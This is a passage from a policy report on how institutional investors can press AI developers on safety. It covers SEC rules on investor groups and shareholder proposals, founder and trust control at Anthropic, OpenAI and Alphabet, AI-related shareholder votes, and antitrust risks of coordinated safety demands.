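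SEC investigators wanted to know whether members of Climate Action 100+ had formed a group without reporting it. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* that the coalition changed its rules in April 2021, a month before Exxon's annual meeting, so that it could flag director elections, and then flagged Exxon's. After the meeting, the chief executive of Ceres emailed BlackRock that its votes had "helped to change the course of history." According to Almazora, the SEC also described how some pension funds in the coalition had pushed the asset managers to take tougher positions.

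In the SEC's view, investors can form a group without an explicit agreement. If a coalition singles out a particular election, its members then vote in a coordinated way, and some of them try to influence how others vote, those facts together could be circumstantial evidence of an agreement.

Shareholders do not form a group just by voting the same way. They read the same accounts and often reach the same conclusion. Most of them support most directors, so if matching votes were enough, nearly all the shareholders of a typical company would form a group every year.

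Matching votes prove little about whether investors agreed to vote together. In the Exxon vote, State Street, which belonged to Climate Action 100+, and Vanguard, which never did, each supported two of the four rival candidates. Messages in which members promised each other their votes would be much better evidence. The Ceres email thanking voters is weak evidence, because people also thank voters who never promised them anything.

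BlackRock had said when it joined that it would keep sole discretion over its votes. As Hunter describes the SEC's position, such a disclaimer counts only if the member behaves accordingly. A manager could show this with its own written analysis from before the vote, or with a record of sometimes voting against the coalition. BlackRock has such a record because it opposed flagged resolutions while it was a member. Climate campaigners saw those votes as disloyal, but they now help protect BlackRock. A manager that had followed every flag after calls from other members would find it harder to show that it had decided for itself.

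Members could also lose the right to use the short form without forming a group. The SEC wrote that belonging to an organisation whose stated purpose is to influence control of a specific company, for example by promoting rival directors, "could be a factor" in losing that right. Hunter reads the warning more broadly, as covering any coalition that pursues specific policies at specific companies. If Hunter is right, the largest managers would risk losing the short form by joining an AI safety coalition with a list of target developers, even if the coalition stayed out of board elections.

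The report is not a rule, and the SEC avoided a court test of its reasoning by not bringing a case. The report also does not fit easily with the September clarification. Hunter cites the law firm Cooley, which thinks the report is in tension with the staff's assurance about meetings that companies request. A future commission may take a different view, since the SEC had only two members in October 2026, both Republicans.

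Managers will probably follow it anyway. Almazora quotes an SEC official who told the Financial Times that the investors at Exxon "came very close to not being passive". Prentice and Kerber (2026) report in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* that the SEC wants large shareholders to understand their obligations before the 2027 season of annual meetings. A manager that joins a similar campaign after that would find it hard to argue that it had not been warned.

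### The rule behind shareholder proposals

Submitting a non-binding shareholder proposal is one of the safest things investors can do together, but the SEC now wants to abolish the federal rule that makes it cheap. Since 1942, Rule 14a-8 has required companies to print qualifying proposals in the proxy materials they send to all shareholders. Proponents don't have to pay for their own mailing, so a church fund can put a proposal about AI to every shareholder of a trillion-dollar company.

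The SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 on September 16, 2026, mainly because it now believes that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC also argues that the original justifications have not held up and that people use the rule to influence companies in ways its makers did not intend. The SEC dislikes making judgments about state law when it applies the rule, and thinks that states and companies would have developed their own arrangements without a federal rule. It estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal.

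A second change would make it harder to win a vote on a proposal that the company leaves out of its materials. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card authorise management to vote their shares. At present, management often can't use those cards to vote against a proposal that is raised at the meeting but isn't on the card. The new rule would let management do so unless the shareholder ticked a box to prevent it.

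Suppose, hypothetically, that shareholders vote 100 million shares, 80 million of them by the company's card, and that holders of 8 million of those 80 million tick the box to withhold authority from management. Management can then vote 72 million shares against the proposal, which loses even if all the other 28 million support it. The SEC's proposing release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), lists an alternative in which management would have no authority unless the shareholder ticked the box to grant it.

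Opponents argue that the SEC counted the costs of proposals and ignored the benefits. McRitchie, who has collected their evidence, calls proposals a cheap early-warning system that adds about a page to a document the company already sends. He cites a study in which companies' shares rose by 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, more than three times what the SEC expects all companies to save in a year. He also points to proxy access, which lets some shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot and which spread from six companies to about 800.

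This evidence is strong for governance proposals but weak for proposals on AI safety. Environmental and social proposals get much less support, so few pass. An investor who wants a developer to bear costs for the sake of other companies also can't promise that the developer's share price will rise. Proxy access may still be the more useful precedent, because it spread to hundreds of companies even though investors had to request it one company at a time.

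If the SEC goes ahead, state law and each company's bylaws will decide whether shareholders can put a proposal on the ballot. Boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. According to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as Delaware, Texas and other states take up a question they haven't had to answer for 80 years. States compete to attract companies, and executives have a lot of say in where a company incorporates. Investors who sent the same proposal to several AI developers might find that one had to include it and another could refuse.

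The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026, but the public comment period ended on November 20 and the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meetings. McRitchie wants Congress to hold hearings before the vote and to be ready to overturn the decision or write the rule into law, which he says even some supporters of rescission favour. Since November 2025, SEC staff have not answered most companies that ask whether they may exclude a proposal, so more of these disputes end up in court.

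### Proxy advisers

Many pension funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every vote, so they pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote. The best known are ISS and Glass Lewis. In December 2025 an executive order directed the SEC to examine whether proxy advisers can turn their clients into a group. Hunter reports that the SEC is in court seeking voting data from ISS, and that it could approach the question using its reasoning about Climate Action 100+.

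The theory looks weak for clients who separately buy the same advice, since the SEC accepts that investors don't form a group just by independently voting the same way. It would be stronger if several funds asked an adviser to write a voting policy on AI safety and then promised one another to follow it. Losing access to advisers would hurt funds with small staffs the most, because they would struggle to judge a technical proposal about testing AI models on their own.

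### The risk of each joint act

The ratings below are inferences from the SEC's guidance and its October report. The middle column matters only if the investors together own more than 5% of the company, and the last column concerns a manager that owns more than 5% by itself.

| Act | Risk of forming a group | Risk of losing Schedule 13G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing research on an AI developer | Low, unless a large investor tips off others about its coming Schedule 13D | Low |
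| Sending a joint letter | Low if it only makes recommendations; high if the signers promise to vote together | Low if it only gives views; high if it threatens votes against directors |
| Holding a joint meeting with management | Low if the investors only talk | Low if the company requests it; higher if the investors press for a specific change |
| Submitting a joint non-binding proposal | Low while Rule 14a-8 exists; unclear afterwards | Low, unless the manager ties its votes on directors to the result |
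| Flagging a vote to coalition members | Moderate; high if members then lobby each other and vote in a coordinated way | Moderate, and higher if the vote is on rival directors |
| Backing a joint board candidate | Very high, because agreeing to vote for each other's candidates forms a group | Very high, because calling for the election of rival directors rules out the short form |

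## What investors have asked of AI developers, and how far their votes reach

Investors have mostly asked AI developers for published principles, reports and board oversight. They have rarely asked about catastrophic risk, and the clearest changes have come at companies that don't train frontier models. This is partly because founders, a trust or a nonprofit control most of the leading developers, so a pension fund's proposal could fail even if every ordinary shareholder voted for it.

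### Who controls the developers

Microsoft and Amazon are the large AI companies most exposed to shareholder votes. Each share has one vote and no shareholder is close to holding a majority, so enough investors acting together could pass a proposal or remove a director. Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give founders' shares ten votes each instead of the ordinary one. The other developers have more unusual arrangements.

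| Developer | Who holds control | What other shareholders can do with their votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No single holder | Pass a non-binding proposal or remove a director |
| Alphabet | Its two founders, with just over half the votes | Protest |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Protest |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors, and founders with 50.1% of the votes | Protest |
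| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board | Nothing, because the company isn't listed |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, who held most of the votes before the two companies merged | Protest at most |

OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in 2025 but technically remained under the control of a nonprofit, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it received only about a quarter of the shares in the reorganisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 and gave safety work as the reason, Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half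 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A listing would let index funds buy shares, but the foundation would still choose the board unless OpenAI also changed that rule.

SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). SpaceX then planned to start trading around June 12 at a valuation of up to $1.75 trillion, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup After $965B Valuation Surge*.

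Foreign investors can buy shares in some Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, though a partnership of senior Alibaba managers has the right to nominate most of Alibaba's directors. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, an investment company listed in Amsterdam, so a European pension fund could raise AI safety with Prosus as well as with Tencent. Neither route works for a developer like DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

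OpenAI and Anthropic give shareholders the least say of any of the developers, but their directors have the most legal freedom to put safety first. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, they could openly justify a delay by the harm it spares other people. These boards can therefore accept a universal owner's argument more easily, but investors have no vote that could make them do so.

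### What an Anthropic share buys

Anthropic started trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It had priced its shares at $83, above the range it first proposed, and a press estimate valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The listing let ordinary pension funds invest in a frontier developer whose main business is AI, but gave them very little say in the company.

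Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. According to the company filing quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% of the votes and elects every director whom the trust doesn't choose. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in proportion to the public's votes, which would in effect let the Class A holders decide. With seven founders voting yes or no, this could happen only if some abstained or left. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

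The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and exists to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees will fill the vacant fifth seat.

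According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, a board committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat of the trust's four, or its removal of that seat's director without cause, and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Public shareholders can decide who sits on the board only if most of the founders fail to agree on how to vote their share.

Outside investors had more formal power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of preferred stock elected one of the seven directors at that time. The founders' share now carries the right to elect that director. loops also noted in October 2026 that the trust agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check whether a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

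The structure may still be better for safety than ordinary shareholder control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and the Class F share lets them keep their votes as they do. A founder with few shares left loses little money if a safety measure lowers the company's value. But nobody can hold that founder to account if they stop caring about safety, and investors who disagree can only sell.

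Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years without much success, because they also want to own the companies that have them. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. A fund manager who refused to buy stocks with unequal voting rights would have missed those higher returns.

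Investors have more bargaining power when a company needs their money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market and ask shareholders for patience. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimated it would net about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. It may therefore not need to raise more money for some time.

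### Reaching a developer through its shareholders

An investor that can't outvote Anthropic's founders would gain no votes by pressing Amazon or Alphabet, which own large stakes in the company. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one. The investor would also have to persuade Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control Alphabet.

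Any influence these companies have over Anthropic comes from doing business with it. Google bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic listed its shares, and the purchase cut the further financing Anthropic could request from Google by half, to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of stock. A supplier or lender can attach conditions to what it provides, but it also profits when its customer uses more computing power, so it has little reason to ask the customer to slow down.

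Microsoft is the most promising of the indirect routes. Its shareholders can outvote its management, it received about 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 reorganisation, and it supplies OpenAI with computing power. It doesn't choose OpenAI's board, but investors could ask Microsoft what it knows about the safety of the models it pays for and sells. Asking this would also help protect Microsoft's own value, so an asset manager could do it without relying on the universal ownership argument.

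Some sovereign wealth funds invest in developers directly. Singapore's GIC was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Before it invests, a fund can ask for things that a small shareholder can't. Investors can have this leverage even in a boom. EconoTimes reported that investors were less interested in OpenAI's latest round than the company had expected, and that OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion.

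### How to read a vote at a founder-controlled company

In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for an assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. It won 14.3% of the vote, but that total includes the founders' votes, so it doesn't show how much support the proposal had among other shareholders.

Call total support T and the founders' share of the votes f. If the founders vote against the proposal, all the support comes from the other shareholders, and the proportion of them in favour is

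T / (1 − f)

Page and Brin hold about 52% of Alphabet's votes. Dividing 14.3% by the remaining 48% gives support of about 30% among other shareholders.

The actual figure was higher. SHARE, the Canadian investor organisation that filed the proposal, puts support among independent shareholders at 37.7% (Makinde and Lee, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 briefing). This is consistent with overall support of 14.3% only if insiders cast about 62% of the votes, since 14.3 divided by 37.7 is about 0.38.

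The difference between 52% and 62% is probably because other insiders also own ten-vote shares and some ordinary shareholders didn't vote. In early 2025, Alphabet had about 0.86 billion ten-vote shares, with 8.6 billion votes, and about 5.8 billion ordinary shares with one vote each. The ten-vote shares therefore had about 60% of the votes. If a tenth of the ordinary shares weren't voted, the ten-vote shares made up 8.6 billion of the 13.8 billion votes cast, or 62%.

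The proposal could have won at most 38% of the vote, even with the support of every other shareholder, so the usual 50% is not a meaningful benchmark for its result.

The calculation also changes comparisons between companies. In the same year, a proposal at Amazon about data centres and climate goals won 20%, compared with 14.3% at Alphabet. But Amazon has only one class of shares, and among investors other than Alphabet's founders, support for the Alphabet proposal was almost twice as high as support for the Amazon one.

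The index-fund managers' votes may also obscure support among other independent shareholders. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast a quarter of the independent votes at Alphabet and all three opposed the proposal, about half of the remaining independent votes were in favour. A board that cared about its shareholders' opinions would have reason to take notice, though it has no obligation to.

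### The coalition for ethical AI

Investors already press technology companies about AI through the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores companies against the UN's development goals, started it in 2022. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management, up from 32 with $6.9 trillion at its launch. Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International lead the investor group. The coalition includes Scottish Widows and several church funds, but none of the Big Three.

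Like Climate Action 100+, the coalition sends small groups of investors to talk to chosen companies. It began with one request, that companies publish ethical principles for AI. Since February 2024 it has asked companies to do four things and report on them publicly:

- adopt ethical principles for how they develop, use or buy AI;
- put in place strong governance and oversight of AI;
- show how they apply the principles to particular products and services;
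- assess the impact of their AI, especially on human rights in high-risk uses.

None of these requests is about catastrophic risk. The coalition doesn't ask developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, to protect models from theft or to hold back a model that fails a test. It comes closest in its questions for companies, where it asks for evidence that testers, including outside experts where possible, have attacked a system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Such testing could cover catastrophic dangers, but a company could also satisfy the question by testing only for offensive language.

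The coalition's list of targets also leaves out the specialist developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though it has approached Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The omission made sense when members could own shares only in listed companies, but that reason no longer applies to Anthropic, given its listing.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) lists 76 companies, of which 52 (68%) responded in some way and 31 (41%) agreed to a meeting. Software and platform companies were less likely to respond (10 of 17) than electronics and chip companies (16 of 20) or telecoms operators (15 of 20).

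The overall response rate overstates how much the largest developers engaged. The coalition counts Alphabet and Amazon among the companies that responded, but says Microsoft was the only large American cloud company to go beyond a cursory acknowledgement. Microsoft shared detailed information and let investors talk to its chief responsible AI officer. Meta, Apple and Nvidia didn't respond at all by the coalition's count, although a first conversation with some of the largest hardware companies in 2024 had gone well. Alibaba and Tencent were generally more responsive than the American platforms, which weakens the common assumption that Western investors can't talk to Chinese developers.

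Founder control doesn't explain this pattern very well, since Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have no controlling founder either, and they ignored the coalition or barely replied. Size may matter more. Even $11.3 trillion spread across the world's markets gives the members only a small stake in a company worth several trillion dollars, and its executives hear from many other campaigners too.

The coalition's main success came in its first phase, when 19 of its 44 target companies published AI principles for the first time. Some told investors privately that the coalition had prompted them or sped them up. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, which gave boards that had never discussed AI a strong reason to discuss it, and governments were writing AI laws. Among the 200 companies the World Benchmarking Alliance scores, the number with principles rose from 44 in early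 2023 to 71 in September 2024, and the coalition hadn't approached all of them. Without a comparison like Hastreiter's for Climate Action 100+, nobody can say how many of the 19 would have published anyway.

Publishing principles is also the easiest thing the coalition asks for. The number of companies with an AI ethics committee or similar body rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, which is a more substantial change if those committees can stop a product. Few companies assess the human rights effects of their AI, and according to the report, Microsoft is the only platform company to have published detailed findings. Among companies with principles, the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, but the number rose from about 31 to about 38 because many more companies had principles.

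The coalition now recommends that investors press harder when a company doesn't answer, by approaching its board, naming it publicly or filing a shareholder proposal. It also warns investors against coordinating directly with campaign groups, because this can backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

### What shareholders have voted on

Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related proposals that shareholders filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. These are the main ones they report:

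| Year | Company | Request | Proponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Microsoft | Annual report on misinformation from generative AI | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 21% of all votes |
| 2024 | Alphabet | Same | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 45.7% of independent votes |
| 2024 | Meta | Same | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 53.6% of independent votes |
| 2024 | Netflix | Report on its use of AI, board oversight and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO | 43.3% |
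| 2024 | Apple | Same | AFL-CIO | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Disney, Comcast | Similar report | AFL-CIO | Withdrawn after an agreement |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Assessment of AI-driven advertising's effects on human rights | SHARE | 14.3% of all votes, 37.7% of independent votes |
| 2025 | Amazon | Report on meeting climate goals while building data centres | Majority Action | 20% |

The AFL-CIO is the main US trade union federation, and Open MIC is a non-profit that campaigns on technology companies. Arjuna Capital is one of the two investors that Exxon sued in 2024. For the 2026 meetings, Majority Action filed proposals at Meta and Alphabet like the one at Amazon.

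All of these proposals request a report or an assessment, not limits on a model. They concern misinformation, discrimination, jobs and energy. These harms matter, but only energy demand would much affect the rest of a diversified portfolio. We can therefore infer little from the votes about how investors would treat a proposal on catastrophic risk. The votes do suggest that investors like modest requests about AI more than most social causes. Every proposal in the table that went to a vote beat the 2025 average of 11.6% for environmental and social proposals, though the table is only a selection. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) gives a fuller count for 2025. Shareholders voted on 18 AI-related proposals that year, of which eight won more than 20% of the independent vote and five won more than 30%.

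The largest asset managers gave such proposals little support. In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on at US companies, and BlackRock supported about 4%. Legal & General and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which publishes its votes before meetings, both backed the AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple.

The Big Three asset managers may have decided the result at Netflix. The proposal fell 6.7 percentage points short of a majority, and they usually cast about a quarter of the votes. If all three opposed it, it would have passed easily with their support. The same is true at Apple, where the proposal fell 12.5 points short. So at companies without a controlling founder, the stewardship departments of these three managers can determine whether a well-supported proposal wins a majority.

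This route may soon close for small investors, because the SEC has proposed rescinding the rule that puts their proposals on the ballot.

### What pension funds say they will do

Most large American investors have no public position on AI votes. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mention AI in their voting policies. Two smaller public funds do, in San Francisco and Vermont, and Railpen has the most developed policy of the three:

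| | San Francisco | Vermont | Railpen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it expects of companies | Ethical safeguards, board oversight and directors who understand AI | Responsible development and clear disclosure of the board's role | Accountability for social and environmental effects, in proportion to the risk |
| Whose harm counts | Shareholders | Shareholders | Society as well as the company |
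| When it may oppose a director | After poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm | After poor oversight has materially affected shareholders | After an egregious social impact, if the company has also fallen short on governance |
| AI proposals | No commitment in its AI policy | No commitment in its AI policy | Will consider supporting them, for example on board oversight or misinformation |

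Railpen's policy fits universal ownership much better than San Francisco's or Vermont's. If someone used a developer's model to attack hospitals and the developer's own shares didn't fall, San Francisco and Vermont would have no clear reason to act under their policies, but Railpen could vote against the director responsible for AI.

A more serious weakness of all three policies is that the funds oppose directors only after harm has occurred. San Francisco says outright that it will generally not base votes on AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. That rule is sensible for biased hiring software, where a company can correct its mistake and compensate people, but it is a poor one for catastrophes. A developer could skip its safety tests for years, and these funds would have no stated reason to oppose its directors until something went badly wrong.

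In separate documents, Norway's fund and Legal & General put most of the responsibility on companies that make or own AI systems, and both want independent assessments and audits of those systems. The Norwegian fund also counts human oversight and control as part of responsible AI. An investor could use these expectations to request that outside experts test a frontier model before release. The documents don't include this request, but a coalition could use their wording, which two large shareholders have already accepted.

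Some investors focus on companies that are more likely to listen. Federated Hermes, which has AI safety among its five themes, concentrates on small and medium-sized companies that build AI into business software, partly because it gets better access to their managers. California's teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, met executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workers, in industries such as retail and healthcare. These conversations may well improve how businesses use AI, but they don't affect how developers build it, and an unsafe frontier model would still reach all those businesses.

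Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions with more than $17 trillion, in which 96% said they were actively investing in AI. This supports the sceptics' suspicion that owners may prefer faster AI development, although an investor can hold AI shares and still want better testing.

Software may soon cast some of these votes. According to Majority Action, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems. The group worries that such systems will ignore harm to the wider portfolio if they learn from past votes and ordinary financial measures. A manager could avoid this by instructing the system to consider that harm. The change might even help, since a stewardship team with hundreds of companies per person has little time to study a technical proposal about AI.

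### Investors and AI regulation

Investors could also ask governments for rules that bind every developer, including the ones they can't outvote, but they have been slow to start. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026, and Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams of the PRI reported that the most striking thing about the event was that the investment community was largely absent from the stage. Governments there wanted better evidence about AI's risks, and the two think investors could supply some of it because they can see where AI starts to cost companies money.

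That evidence would be most useful for common harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, and of little use for assessing a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams acknowledge that evidence may appear too late for policy to help, and argue that this can't excuse inaction.

Members of investor coalitions seem worried enough about AI to join one on AI safety. In a poll at the PRI's anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents thought that AI could do at least as much damage as climate change over the next five years. The attendees are not typical investors, but they are the people who would staff such a coalition.

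### Requests that led to a change

The best-documented changes came from talks with companies that don't develop frontier AI. After meetings with SHARE, the Canadian software company Open Text gave its audit committee explicit responsibility for AI risks and strengthened its human rights policy. Lightspeed, another Canadian company, made a similar change to its board's duties, and Kinaxis and Cognizant strengthened their commitments on AI and human rights. SHARE says it contributed to the changes at most of these companies, which is fair, since other shareholders and customers were probably asking too.

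Disney and Comcast reached agreements with the AFL-CIO before its proposals came to a vote. Voting results leave out such agreements and mostly cover companies that refused, so they make shareholder proposals look less effective than they are.

Among the large developers, Microsoft has conceded the most to shareholders. After they objected that government agencies were using some of its products to abuse human rights, it hired a law firm to do an independent assessment and published the findings. An outside safety test of a frontier model would also let outsiders examine the company's work, but it would require much deeper access and could delay a product.

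These concessions cost little compared with the companies' revenues, and none is known to have delayed an AI model. Climate Action 100+ likewise found that boards accepted committees and distant targets but resisted expensive changes. Investors have seldom made expensive requests of AI developers, so it is largely untested whether developers would refuse them.

Alphabet, Apple, Amazon and Netflix let their proposals go to a vote, and none of the votes brought a clear concession. Alphabet and Microsoft publish reports on responsible AI, but they were already doing so. The strongest result in the table was at Meta, where most independent votes favoured a report on AI misinformation, but Zuckerberg's shares kept total support to about a fifth at most. The following January, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. That programme covered users'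 posts, not Meta's AI models, but a company that felt bound by the vote would probably have been more careful about misinformation.

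## What a lawful and durable joint demand on AI safety could look like

Investors can jointly ask AI developers for many precautions that don't reduce what the developers sell, and these requests carry the least antitrust risk. The coal case went ahead because the states alleged both an agreement among investors and a fall in output that raised prices. A coalition on AI safety can protect itself on both points by choosing demands that don't reduce output and by not requiring members to make commitments to each other.

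### Ranking demands by legal exposure

The ratings below apply when investors with a large combined stake make the same demand of several competing AI developers. No court has considered such a demand, so the ratings are inferences from the coal ruling.

| Demand | How the coal reasoning would apply | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a board committee oversight of AI risk | Output doesn't change, and federal enforcers accept that managers may discuss oversight | Very low |
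| Publish a safety framework | Output doesn't change, but release dates in the framework could help rivals coordinate | Low |
| Report serious incidents | Output doesn't change, and past incidents reveal little about future plans | Low |
| Admit independent evaluators | Output changes only if evaluators can hold up a release | Low to moderate |
| Delay a release | Customers get less for a time, and older models may stay expensive | High |
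| Cap capability | Customers never get the better product, much as with a quota on coal | Very high |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish theirs, as Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted when explaining why the company supported it. New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws too. A company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone, so investors can safely ask every developer to comply fully and to publish worldwide what it gives one state. Such requests also achieve less, because the law already requires most of what investors would be asking for.

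Requests for disclosure still carry some legal risk. As Cleary Gottlieb pointed out, the judge in the coal case counted the managers' aligned votes on disclosure among the signs that they had coordinated. If three large managers voted against the same directors because of missing safety reports, and the developers later released fewer models and raised their prices, a plaintiff could cite the votes as evidence of an agreement, even though nobody had asked for fewer models.

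Investors can ask a developer not to release a model that fails the developer's own published tests. Any delay then depends on that model and not on what rivals do. If investors instead ask every developer to wait six months, customers lose out even if none of the models is dangerous.

### The lawsuit over slowing AI

Subscribers to AI chatbots have already sued over an alleged agreement to delay. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal deal that lowers the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent paying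 subscribers nationwide (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any of these companies may slow down by itself. They object only to an alleged agreement, which they trace to a July statement signed by staff at several AI companies. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, and didn't ask any company to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Courts generally protect joint appeals to the government from antitrust claims, so the statement looks like poor evidence of an illegal agreement.

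The public replies to Amodei are not much better evidence of an agreement. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", expresses an opinion without committing him to anything. The judge in the coal case refused to treat even formal membership of a climate initiative as an agreement. Private talks would help the plaintiffs more, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind that month. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, their case will be stronger than the states' case over coal, because the AI companies compete with each other and make the product themselves.

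### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors.

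The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big technology companies were similarly skeptical. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* A more modest bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

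In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies, such as a Justice Department letter about a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. Another thought the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doesn't name the experts or give a count, so it is a sample of professional opinion and not a survey.

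The agencies could put such guidance in their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000, which they are now rewriting (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). Two groups that usually favour light regulation have asked the agencies to be lenient about safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants favourable treatment for safety standards that are open to everyone, and the Mercatus Center lists joint safety testing among the collaborations that often help competition. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

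Federal guidance would be less useful to investors than to developers. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and states brought the coal case. An investor with a favorable letter from the Justice Department could still be sued in Texas.

### Agreements among developers and among their owners

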